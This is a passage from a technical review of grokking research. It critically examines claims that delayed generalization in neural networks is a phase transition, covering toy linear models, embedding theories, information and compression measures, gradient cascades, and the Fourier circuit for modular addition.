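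Because of the logarithm, a delay of 100 units would need x̄ to match ε to more than 40 decimal places. Most training sets also contain positive examples close to the gap, which makes x_min nearly equal to ε and the delay short. To produce a clear case of grokking, Žunkovič and Ilievski drew ten examples from each class and moved them all outwards by five. With their values of ε = 1 and x̄ = 0.7, this lengthens the delay from roughly 0.3 to 2.9. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), they wrote that the setup displays grokking by construction. In the 2024 version, they acknowledge that typical training sets do not show it.

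The "grokking probability" is the share of training sets for which the final test error is zero. The name is misleading because this share includes sets with no noticeable delay in generalisation. For two examples per class, the probability is 1 − (1 + 2ε)e^(−4ε), or about 20% at ε = 0.1. With 200 per class it rises to about 95%, but the nearest positive example is typically only 0.005 from the gap, and the delay almost disappears.

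Regularization makes success more likely. Weight decay of strength γ multiplies the range of acceptable values of x̄ by 1 + γ. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the size of b instead of its square, adds its strength κ to the limit, so the condition becomes |x̄| < ε(1 + γ) + κ. When the gap is tiny, weight decay barely widens the range, and only the L1 penalty gives a small training set a reasonable chance of success.

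### What the exponent measures

In a second model, the two classes fill D-dimensional balls of radius 1, centred at a distance ε > 1 on either side of the origin. The classifier divides the space with a flat boundary through the origin, and training rotates this boundary. The test error is the fraction of each ball that lies on the wrong side.

When the boundary cuts off a cap of small height δ, the base of the cap has a radius of about √(2δ), so its volume is proportional to δ × δ^((D − 1)/2) = δ^((D + 1)/2). The height shrinks steadily with time, so the error vanishes with exponent (D + 1)/2, which is 1 in one dimension and 2 in three. If the density of examples near the surface grows as (distance from the surface)^(−ξ), the exponent becomes (D + 1 − 2ξ)/2.

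The exponent therefore describes the shape and density of the data at their edge, whereas critical exponents in a magnet come from fluctuations that spread over ever larger distances.

The ball model also has a slow and a fast part. The weight along the line between the two balls settles at a rate of about ε², and the others at the lower rate γ + 1/(D + 2). When the slow weights decide the outcome, Žunkovič and Ilievski estimate the delay as

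ln[ε⁴/(ε⁴ − 1)] / (2γ + 2/(D + 2)).

For D = 5 and γ = 0.01, the estimate is about 0.2 at ε = 2 and about 11 at ε = 1.01, where the balls nearly touch. It assumes a large training set and worst-case training error. Typical training sets again show no delay.

The L1 penalty and weight decay differ more here than in the one-dimensional model. The chance of reaching zero test error falls exponentially with D without an L1 penalty, but exceeds 90% for any D ≥ 2 with a well-chosen one. Chance irregularities in the training set lead the classifier to put small weights on irrelevant directions. The L1 penalty sets these weights to exactly zero, whereas weight decay only shrinks them.

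### Learning a cellular automaton

Žunkovič and Ilievski tested the theory on rule 30, a cellular automaton. Each cell in a row has the value +1 or −1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour is −1, the next value is +1 when the cell or its right neighbour is +1, and −1 otherwise. If the left neighbour is +1, these results are reversed.

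A tensor network, a large array built from products of small ones, turns the task into a linear classification problem. It assigns one matrix to each cell value. For a given cell, the network multiplies the matrices of all the cells to its left and, separately, those of all the cells to its right. It then normalizes the two products and combines them with the cell's own value. With 2 × 2 matrices, this yields eight numbers regardless of the row's length. Rows of all lengths become points in a space of fixed dimension, and a linear classifier predicts the next value from these points.

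They first drew the matrices at random, kept those that let a linear classifier solve the task, and trained only the classifier. The table compares their fitted exponents with those the ball model gives for the measured dimension and ξ.

| Matrices | Effective dimension | Measured ξ | Exponent from the ball model | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Example 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
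| Example 3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.84 |

Žunkovič and Ilievski consider the agreement reasonable in two of the three cases. However, they derived the formula for ξ between 0 and 1, and all three values are above 1. A moderate amount of weight decay raises the chance of success in the ball model, but in a sample of 20,000 random choices of matrices, weight decay lowered the share that led to a solvable problem.

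Another experiment used matrices that record exactly the values of the two neighbours. Only four neighbourhoods are possible, and the average test error fell to zero in a single jump of ¼, which the paper calls a first-order transition. The task was the same as before, but the features were now a few separate points instead of a continuous cloud. In this usage, the order of the transition depends on whether the features are continuous or discrete.

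Finally, Žunkovič and Ilievski trained the matrices together with the classifier, and delayed generalization became typical. The exponent, averaged over about 1,000 starting points, was about 2.5 without regularization, 0.9 with weight decay and 0.7 with an L1 penalty. In the linear theory, regularization does not change the exponent, but they had not expected that theory to hold for the full model, which is nonlinear. On average, the effective dimension of the features dropped sharply just before the error reached zero, but some runs generalized without any visible structure in the features.

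### Whether a kink in time is a phase transition

Žunkovič and Ilievski defend the term by analogy. Their order parameter is the test error, which is averaged over all possible examples, as magnetization is over all configurations of a magnet. Their control parameter is training time, which they compare to inverse temperature. A true singularity requires something infinite, which in their model is the test set. The error would fall in small steps if the test set were finite, but an average over infinitely many examples can have an exact kink.

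The analogy fails on the points that matter most in physics. The one-dimensional model has a single adjustable number, b, which changes smoothly as it passes ε. The kink exists because the data end abruptly at the gap. If the density of examples rose gradually from zero at the edge of the gap, the error would vanish with an exponent of two, and there would be no kink. Physicists do sometimes apply the term to singularities in time, but for systems with very many interacting parts. Here, a larger test set adds no interacting parts, and no fluctuations diverge.

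The model's final state also changes, which is closer to the usual meaning. The final test error starts to rise from zero as x̄ passes ε. But this happens only because the threshold settles outside the gap, and b approaches its final value at the same rate on both sides of x̄ = ε. Near a continuous transition, relaxation itself slows down, which physicists call critical slowing down. In the earlier example with F(m) = a m²/2 + m⁴/4, a system that moves downhill returns to m = 0 at a rate proportional to a, which vanishes at the transition. The one-dimensional model lacks this slowing, and its delay grows only because the edge of the gap lies ever closer to the point where b stops.

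### Linear regression with too few examples

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) analyses a model in which the rate does vanish. Each input is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution. A teacher computes a fixed weighted sum of these numbers, and a student learns its weights from n examples by gradient descent on the squared error.

New inputs vary equally in all directions, but a finite training set varies less in some directions than in others. If its variance along one direction is v, the student's error in that direction shrinks as e^(−2ηvt), where η is the learning rate. Averaged over directions, the losses are approximately

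training loss = average of v e^(−4ηvt), test loss = average of e^(−4ηvt).

An error in a low-variance direction hardly affects the training loss, so training corrects it slowly, but it counts fully in the test loss.

When d and n are both large, random matrix theory gives the distribution of v. For d < n, the smallest value is

s = (1 − √(d/n))².

The slowest directions dominate late in training. Both losses then shrink as e^(−4ηst), apart from slower-varying factors, and the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/s. The student needs extra time to reduce the test loss by this factor, so

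delay ≈ ln(1/s)/(4ηs).

With η = 0.01, the formula gives about 700 steps at d/n = 0.5, 56,000 at 0.9 and 10 million at 0.99.

At d = n the slowest rate is zero. With fewer examples than inputs (n < d), the training set does not vary in a fraction 1 − n/d of the directions, and the test loss never falls below this fraction. The final test loss rises continuously from zero as d/n increases past one, and relaxation becomes arbitrarily slow as d/n approaches one from below. This is much closer to a continuous transition than a kink in time is, because a control parameter, d/n, separates different final states and the number of weights can grow without limit.

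The sudden rise in accuracy, however, is an artefact of how accuracy is defined. Predictions in regression are never exactly right, so Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below 0.001. The test loss starts at 1. By their formula, a 99% fall in the loss raises accuracy only to about 25%, and accuracy reaches 95% when the loss has fallen 4,000-fold. Nothing in the training changes when accuracy jumps. They conclude that grokking here involves no transition from memorization to understanding. The test loss does lag behind the training loss, but it falls from the start, unlike in the division run of Power and colleagues.

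The model produces a delay without weight decay, and its teacher uses every input, so a local rule is not needed either. With more inputs than examples, weight decay removes the student's random starting weights from the directions that the data do not cover, but it cannot recover the teacher's weights there. Levi and colleagues also found that their formulas describe some networks with one hidden layer, including one with 200 nonlinear neurons, though they expect networks this wide to behave almost linearly. Miller and colleagues widened the gap between training and test accuracy by adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs, which is consistent with the role of d/n. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can also occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay.

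### Classification near the edge of separability

In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) study a classification task, in which accuracy needs no artificial tolerance. The two classes differ along one useful direction, and the other d directions contain only noise. After multiplying each example by its label, one can state the task as giving every example a positive score

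b + S·x,

where b is the weight on the useful direction, S holds the weights on the noise, and each component of the noise x has standard deviation σ. The accuracy on new examples is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below b/(σ|S|). For perfect generalization, b must outgrow |S| without limit.

The logistic loss used here can always fall further if the weights grow in a suitable direction. The result of long training depends on whether the noise alone can separate the training set, meaning that some direction S gives S·x > 0 for every training example. If such a direction exists, b and |S| keep growing in a fixed ratio, and the test accuracy stays below 100%. If none exists, |S| settles at a finite value while b keeps growing as the logarithm of the training time, and the test accuracy approaches 100%.

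Wendel (1962) proved that the probability that such a direction exists equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For large n, this probability rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as d/n passes ½, within a window about 1/√n wide. The window narrows as n grows, as expected of a phase transition, from about 0.1 for 100 examples to 0.005 for the 40,000 that Beck and colleagues use.

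Just below the threshold, no direction separates the noise perfectly, but some almost do, and |S| settles at a very large value. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a version that has only two training points, where

σ|S| → ln[1/(1 − 2d/n)] / (2 − 2d/n),

which diverges at d/n = ½. Strong noise makes |S| grow quickly, so the classifier fits the training set largely through the noise and does poorly on new examples. The useful weight b must then catch up. Because b grows only logarithmically, doubling it means squaring the training time. In the meantime the test loss rises before it falls, as it does in the original grokking experiments.

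Beck and colleagues find that the delay diverges only if d/n approaches the threshold of ½ and σ also grows without limit. With weaker noise, |S| grows too slowly to get far ahead of b. However, the common optimizer Adam produces a clear delay even at σ = 1. Perfect generalization with only about two examples per dimension also requires the useful direction to be almost free of noise. When they added more noise to that direction, the delay remained, but the final accuracy fell short of 100% and the test loss eventually grew.

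Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking occurs near critical points in other settings too, and cite Rubin and colleagues' transition as an example. But that transition is first-order, so a delay there would come from a barrier rather than from a direction in which the loss is nearly flat. Beck and colleagues also describe the divergence in Levi and colleagues' regression model as logarithmic, although the formula for the delay contains the much stronger factor 1/s.

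Modular addition is also a problem for the conjecture, because a linear classifier cannot solve it when each number enters as a separate symbol. Averaged over the whole addition table, the classifier's score for the correct answer equals its average score for all answers, so the correct answer cannot have the highest score everywhere. A network must first construct features that make the answers separable. Beck and colleagues suggest applying their analysis to the features in a network's last layer, but have not done so. The analysis would describe the delay only if the features form early and the final classifier learns slowly. The rule-30 experiments give some reason to doubt this, since the delay became typical only when Žunkovič and Ilievski trained the features as well.

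## Criticality inferred from quantities measured during training

Several groups have studied how networks form features by tracking a quantity other than accuracy during training, such as the arrangement of the embeddings or the size of the compressed network. They take a peak, a bend or a power law in that quantity around the time of grokking as a sign of a phase transition. Most of these groups measured networks of only one size.

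### An effective theory of embeddings

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, went furthest in deriving a threshold. They mostly studied non-modular addition of the numbers 0 to 9. For each number, their network stores an embedding (a list of adjustable values), written E₀ to E₉. It adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Since a + b and b + a count as the same example, there are 55 pairs.

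The network can generalize if pairs of numbers with the same answer have embeddings with the same sum. For example, if it has learned 6 + 8 = 14, and the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and must also output 14, even if the training set did not contain that pair. Liu and colleagues call four such embeddings a parallelogram. Their representation quality index is the share of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings form. It is 1 when the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, and almost always 0 when they are random.

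To predict how the embeddings move, they replace the true loss with a simpler one, which physicists call an effective theory:

effective loss = average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² / Σ|Eₖ|².

The average runs over pairs of training examples with the same answer, i + j = m + n. The formula leaves out the decoder, which is assumed to fit the training set perfectly and never map two different inputs to the same output. Under this assumption, Eᵢ + Eⱼ must equal Eₘ + Eₙ whenever the two training examples have the same answer.

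Each of these conditions is a linear equation, and enough of them determine the embeddings. For the numbers 0 to 5, seven of the 21 pairs can be enough: 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3. (The paper counts eight because it lists 2 + 4 twice.) They require

E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃, and E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄ = 2E₃.

If E₀ = 0 and E₁ = 1, the others are 2, 3, 4 and 5. Only the position and spacing of the line are free, so every parallelogram is present, including those with unseen pairs.

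For the numbers 0 to 9, random training sets usually determine the line if they contain more than about 40% of the pairs. A rough count explains this value. Once the position and spacing are fixed, the ten embeddings have eight unknowns. A training set with 40% of the pairs has 22, which typically cover about 14 different answers. Each pair beyond the first for an answer adds one equation, so the set gives about eight equations. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach an index of 0.95 also rose sharply near 40%. For permutations of three objects, the threshold was about 50%.

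The theory also explains why networks generalize sooner with more data. Deviations from even spacing shrink exponentially, the slowest at a rate λ₃, the third-smallest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The two smallest are zero because shifting or stretching the line does not change the loss. Below the threshold, λ₃ is usually zero and the embeddings never become evenly spaced. Training stalls for the same reason in Levi and colleagues' regression model, where the data do not cover some directions. Above the threshold, λ₃ grows with the training fraction, so the time to generalize, roughly 1/λ₃, falls. The trained networks followed the predicted trend but did not match the exact times.

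The 40% threshold is specific to this small task. The number of pairs grows as p², but the number of unknowns grows as p, so a larger table needs a smaller fraction of its pairs. By a similar count, less than 10% would be enough for ordinary addition with 97 numbers. Liu and colleagues did not vary p in this experiment, so the resemblance between their threshold and the fractions needed in standard grokking experiments is weak evidence for the theory.

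Modular addition causes a more basic problem. The equations would require the same step from each number to the next, but p steps lead back to the start, so each step would have to be zero. Trained networks avoid this by placing the embeddings on a circle. Pairs of numbers with the same answer then have embedding sums on one line through the centre, but at different distances from it, and the decoder has to ignore the distance. Liu and colleagues saw such a circle in a transformer trained with p = 53 when it generalized perfectly. They acknowledge that the theory would need a different measure of distance in such cases, and that their index can be near zero in a network that generalizes well if the decoder ignores most embedding dimensions.

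### Four phases of learning

In this picture, generalization comes late when the decoder learns much faster than the embeddings. It can then fit the training pairs before the embeddings are in order. Liu and colleagues varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay and sorted the runs into four "phases":

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
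|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

In their maps, grokking lies between comprehension and memorization, and they see it as a result of poorly chosen settings. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, cut the transformer's time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay.

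The maps are useful for finding settings that avoid grokking, but the boundaries depend on cut-offs that the experimenters chose. Nearly identical runs with gaps of 999 and 1,001 steps fall into different phases. Longer training would also turn some memorizing runs into grokking ones. Lowering the required test accuracy to 60%, as the team did for a network that classified handwritten digits, moves the boundaries too. These definitions don't imply a singularity at the phase boundaries.

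### Synergy and redundancy among neurons

Researchers call a quantity that changes steadily while test accuracy is still flat a progress measure. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) derives such measures from the waves that networks use for modular addition, so they apply only to tasks of that kind. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, wanted a measure that works for any task. They chose the O-information, which compares the information that variables share with the information that exists only in their combination. For n variables it is

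Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [H(Zⱼ) − H(all except Zⱼ)],

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

Three bits are enough to show both extremes. If all three are copies of one coin toss, every entropy is 1 and Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1, where a positive value means that redundancy dominates. If instead the first two bits are separate coin tosses and the third records whether they differ, no bit alone helps to predict another, but any two determine the third. Each bit then has an entropy of 1, while any pair and all three together have an entropy of 2. This gives Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1, and a negative value means that synergy dominates.

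Clauw and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on 40% of the pairs for p = 97, with five seeds. The 250 neurons have far too many subsets to check, so they clustered neurons with similar responses into ten groups and searched every subset of those groups. They used the lowest Ω to measure synergy and the highest to measure redundancy.

With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy first rose while redundancy fell, and test loss peaked. Both measures then dropped before rising together. Finally, synergy fell again while redundancy kept rising and test accuracy improved. With a weight decay of 2, a single, larger peak in synergy led directly to generalization. Networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 never grokked, and their synergy stayed lower. Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy could predict grokking, although they say this needs more models and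 statistical tests.

They also trained the synergistic neurons with all the others set to zero. At a weight decay of 2, this smaller network grokked in fewer passes through the data than the full one. However, the synergistic neurons did not differ much from the others in such networks, so the experiment is weak evidence that they are the ones that cause generalization.

Another weakness is that they estimate entropy with a Gaussian approximation, which depends only on correlations between pairs of groups. It can detect synergy when one variable is the sum of two others. But in the example with two coin tosses, all pairwise correlations are zero, so the approximation would give Ω = 0. It can therefore miss the purely collective behaviour that they chose the O-information to find. They also left varying the network's width or depth for later work.

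### Complexity measured by compression

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. No algorithm can compute it in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound. Ordinary compression works badly on a neural network because much of the information in its weights is noise from random initialization and training.

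DeMoss and colleagues therefore remove detail before they compress. They approximate each weight matrix with a lower-rank one, which takes fewer numbers to describe, then round the values and apply bzip2, a standard compression program. They search for the settings that give the smallest file while changing the training loss by less than a chosen tolerance. Their main results use a tolerance of 1. For comparison, guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

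They applied the method to one- and two-layer transformers trained on four operations modulo 113. With regularization, the measured complexity rose as the networks memorized the training set and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, complexity stayed high and the networks did not generalize. They call the rise and fall a complexity phase transition and propose it as the central mechanism of grokking. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, in *Grokking as Simplification*, had also described grokking as compression, using a measure related to the number of linear pieces in a network's function.

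The result depends on the compression method. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the raw weights, the file size hardly changed during training. With rounding but no low-rank approximation, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall did not show up for addition and subtraction in networks with ordinary weight decay. File size is only an upper bound on complexity, so although a small file proves that the final network is simple, the memorizing network may be simpler than its large file suggests, because the compressor may have missed some structure. Part of the fall in file size could therefore come from the weights becoming low-rank, which is the kind of structure this method exploits.

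The paper also relates complexity to an upper bound on the test error, which is informative only if it is below 100%. With the 2,554 training examples used for addition, this would require compressing a transformer of about 200,000 weights to roughly 640 bytes. None of the networks was compressed enough to bring the bound below 100%.

### What a peak at one size can show

A peak in complexity or synergy is good evidence about the order of events. It can reveal that a network is changing internally while its test accuracy is flat, or that it becomes simpler as it generalizes. But a peak does not require a phase transition. Suppose that a network quickly accumulates memorized detail, which weight decay then slowly removes. A simple formula for the amount of detail is

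(1 − e^(−t/10)) e^(−t/1000).

The curve is smooth throughout, rising quickly to a peak at t ≈ 46 and then declining. Neither process involves a barrier or a critical point, and the curve would have the same shape in a network of any size.

A peak in the variation between runs looks more like critical behaviour, because fluctuations grow near a continuous transition. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks of 500 neurons each on half of the addition table for p = 97. They compare the sum of the squared weights to magnetization, and training time to inverse temperature. The sum's variance across runs peaked at epoch 118 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145.

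Differences in timing alone can produce such a peak. If all runs follow the same curve but some are a few epochs ahead of others, then

variance between runs ≈ (slope of the curve)² × variance of the timing.

The variance is therefore largest where the curve is steepest, even if the parts of a network don't affect each other. To separate this effect from critical fluctuations, one could align the runs in time before comparing them, then check whether the remaining peak grows with system size.

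Chen, Wang and colleagues instead use renormalization, a physics method that merges neighbouring units into blocks and calculates how the interactions between them change. Neurons have no positions, so the team first arranges them in a line with strongly interacting neurons close together. It then merges adjacent pairs, reducing 500 neurons to 250 blocks. The resulting critical exponents agree with those fitted directly to the training curves to within 1–10%.

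They report that interactions weaken with distance along the line but not along a random ordering, and take this as evidence that the line is meaningful. But an ordering designed to put strong interactions close together would produce some weakening even if the interactions were random. A better control would shuffle the interactions and then apply the same ordering method. Merging neurons inside a network of width 500 also cannot replace training networks of other widths. They describe their thermodynamic terms as effective descriptions, which fairly limits the claim.

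### Cascades of gradients

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Ping Wang, 2026) varies the size of the network and connects grokking to self-organized criticality, the tendency of some systems to reach a critical state without outside tuning. A sandpile, for example, steepens as grains fall on it until it produces avalanches of many different sizes, whereas iron is critical only at one temperature. *Self-organized criticality in neural networks* (2021) had already argued on theoretical grounds that learning generally leads neural networks to a self-organized critical state.

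Wang borrows a rule from a model of earthquakes, in which a block under too much stress slips and passes some of the stress to its neighbours. In the network, gradients replace stress. The gradient of a weight is the slope of the loss as that weight changes. The rule works as follows:

- A random graph connects each weight to about four others on average. The links have no relation to the network's own connections.
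- The threshold is the 90th percentile of the gradients' absolute values.
- Any gradient above the threshold keeps 70% of its value and passes the remaining 30% to its neighbours in equal shares.
- The process repeats until no gradient exceeds the threshold, or for at most 20 rounds. The size of the cascade is the total number of times that a gradient passed on a share.

For example, suppose the threshold is 1.0 and four consecutive weights in a longer chain are C, A, B and D, in that order. Each has two neighbours, and only A starts above the threshold.

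| | C | A | B | D | Cascade size so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.34 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 0.20 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 3 |

In the first round, A passes 0.24 to each neighbour, which lifts B above the threshold. In the second round, A and B both pass on a share, and the cascade ends with a size of 3. If B had started at 0.20, it would have stayed below the threshold and the cascade would have had a size of 2.

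Wang measures the largest cascade in networks with different numbers of parameters M and fits the relation

largest cascade ∝ M^D.

If D is 1, the largest cascade grows in proportion to the network.

The first experiment uses XOR, the rule from the coin example, which outputs 1 if the two inputs differ. Wang trained networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, with six seeds each. D was 0.90 ± 0.02 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 ± 0.02 afterwards. Random gradients gave a D of 0.99. Wang interprets the change as a transition from confined cascades to collective ones.

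XOR has only four possible inputs, and the networks trained on all of them. Without a separate test set, the experiment cannot show delayed generalization, only ordinary learning. A jump in accuracy was also inevitable, because accuracy on four examples can change only in steps of 25 percentage points. Wang acknowledges that this is not standard grokking, but considers the task useful for isolating what happens to the gradients. The probe turned the gradient by about 30°, and in this experiment the redistributed gradients updated the weights, so the probe altered the training it was meant to measure.

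### Cascades during modular addition

The companion paper, Wang (2026), *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, examines actual grokking in transformers of six widths, with 6,635 to 115,003 parameters, trained on 80% of the addition table for p = 59. D fell from 1.12 ± 0.02 before grokking to 0.92 ± 0.02 afterwards, whereas it rose for XOR.

Wang proposes that D = 1 attracts both systems and that grokking occurs when they cross it. The measurements fit this proposal poorly. An attractor should hold a system near it, but the XOR networks ended twice as far from 1 as they had started. In modular addition, D was already below 1 at the moment of grokking (0.89 ± 0.03 for p = 59 and 0.91 ± 0.03 for p = 47).

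To check that the probe did not create the effect, Wang also trained networks with unmodified gradients and calculated the cascades separately. Around the time of grokking, D differed between the two versions by up to 0.14 for modular addition and 0.11 for XOR. Wang regards these differences as small, but in modular addition D was only 0.12 above 1 before grokking and 0.08 below 1 afterwards, so a shift of 0.14 could move either value across 1.

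Another control used transformers that never generalized, for which D stayed above 1. At epoch 100, D was about 1.75 for these transformers and 1.02 for those that later grokked, and Wang suggests using it as an early warning. The comparison is uneven because the failed runs came from all available widths and the successful ones from the six main widths. D is a slope across networks of different sizes, so the choice of sizes can affect it. It also can't be calculated for a single training run, so it couldn't be used as an early warning for one.

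Whether D crosses 1 also depends on how one measures time. The transformers took between 29 and 3,000 epochs to grok, so at any given epoch some had grokked and others had not. Wang therefore measures time relative to each run's own grokking epoch. In ordinary training time, D shows no evident crossing. Aligning the runs is reasonable for studying a transition afterwards, but it requires knowing when each run will grok.

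### Whether the exponent describes the network or the probe

The rule makes a D near 1 almost inevitable. The threshold is the 90th percentile, so about 10% of the M gradients exceed it in the first round, however large the network is. With at most 20 rounds, the size of a cascade must lie between about 0.1M and 20M. D must therefore be 1 over a wide enough range of network sizes. Random gradients from one fixed distribution give this value for the same reason, whatever graph connects them. Wang takes that result as proof that D reflects the gradients and not the graph, but it follows from the percentile threshold. In a sandpile, by contrast, each avalanche starts from a single grain, and the pile's state determines how far it spreads.

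The small departure of D from 1 needs explaining. For XOR, D = 1.20 means the largest network has about 1.9 times as many events per parameter as the smallest, since (2,001/81)^0.2 ≈ 1.9, while D = 0.90 means it has about 27% fewer. For the transformers, the largest has about 41% more events per parameter than the smallest before grokking and 20% fewer afterwards. These differences are modest, and a power law is only one way to describe them. When Wang combined all stages of XOR training, he also found an exponent of 1.15 ± 0.06 for the average cascade and 1.00 ± 0.02 for the largest. Both trends cannot continue indefinitely, because the average would eventually exceed the maximum.

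Wang attributes the departures to correlations between gradients, but a change in the distribution of gradient sizes could also produce them. A gradient ten times the threshold passes on a share seven times before it falls below the threshold, even if its neighbours contribute nothing. Its successive sizes, in multiples of the threshold, are 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4, 2.4, 1.7 and 1.2. If wider networks have more such extreme gradients at one stage of training and fewer at another, D will change without any change in how the weights interact. Shuffling the real gradients among the weights would test this, because it destroys correlations but keeps the sizes. If the shuffled gradients gave the same D, the cascades would provide no information beyond the distribution of gradient sizes. Neither paper reports this control.

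The exponent therefore contains some information about the network, since the same probe gives different values before and after learning. But the evidence does not show that this information concerns collective behaviour, let alone criticality. Researchers also disagree about whether the number of parameters is a suitable measure of size. Bi and colleagues vary the modulus instead, arguing that changing the width or parameter count changes the type of model. Width is a legitimate choice when a theory describes the limit of wide networks, as Rubin and colleagues' does, but Wang has no such theory for D. In the XOR experiment, the number of parameters per training example rises from about 20 to 500, so D could simply reflect how spare parameters affect learning.

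## The circuit that computes modular addition

The circuit account starts with how a network solves its task, which researchers don't need to know to measure complexity, synergy or cascades of gradients. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm in the weights of a transformer that had grokked modular addition. They then went back through its training to see when the algorithm had formed.

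The transformer has one layer with 512 neurons. It was trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, with a weight decay of 1, for 40,000 epochs. It fitted the training pairs early, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

### Addition as rotation

Adding modulo p is like adding hours on a clock face with p hours. The network turns each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. Its embedding stores the angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa). To add two angles, it combines products of these values:

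cos w(a + b) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin w(a + b) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos(wc) + sin w(a + b) sin(wc).

In this last step the network does not have to multiply computed values again, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer.

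For example, take p = 7, k = 1 and the sum 3 + 5, which is 1 modulo 7. Each hour on the clock is 51.4°, so 3 becomes (cos, sin) = (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The two formulas give

cos w(a + b) = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and sin w(a + b) = −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78,

which is the position of 1 on the clock. The table shows the resulting scores, along with those for the other two frequencies. (Frequencies above 3 repeat these, since k and p − k give the same cosine.)

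| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

A single frequency ranks the correct answer first, but only 0.38 ahead of the neighbouring answers. With all three frequencies, the waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere, so the lead grows to 3.5.

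A larger modulus makes the extra frequencies more important. With p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal strength, an answer off by 8 would score about 1.4, against 5 for the correct one.

### Evidence from the trained network

For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding contains significant amounts of six, and the rest of the network uses five, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. A sum of five cosines of the form cos w(a + b − c), with one adjustable coefficient each, explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all pairs and all answers. The output weights act mainly on ten directions of the neurons' activity, two per key frequency. The activity along each direction closely follows cos w(a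 + b) or sin w(a + b), which are the intermediate step of the computation.

These matches could still be by-products of some other computation, so Nanda and colleagues used ablation, removing parts of the network's output and measuring the effect. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. A network that relied on a different computation should have failed when only the key frequencies were left.

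Four more networks, trained from other seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, but the frequencies differed from seed to seed. Removing these frequencies raised the test loss to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 expected from guessing. Networks trained with other moduli or larger training sets, and two-layer transformers, also learned variants of the algorithm, though the fit was sometimes looser. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the scores. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies similar tests to networks trained with unconventional learning rules, and removes randomly chosen frequencies as well, as a control.

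### When the circuit forms

Knowing the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could follow the circuit through training with two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the circuit improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are missing. It is low as long as the network can answer those pairs from memory. Together with the ordinary losses, these measures divide training into three stages:

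| Stage | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

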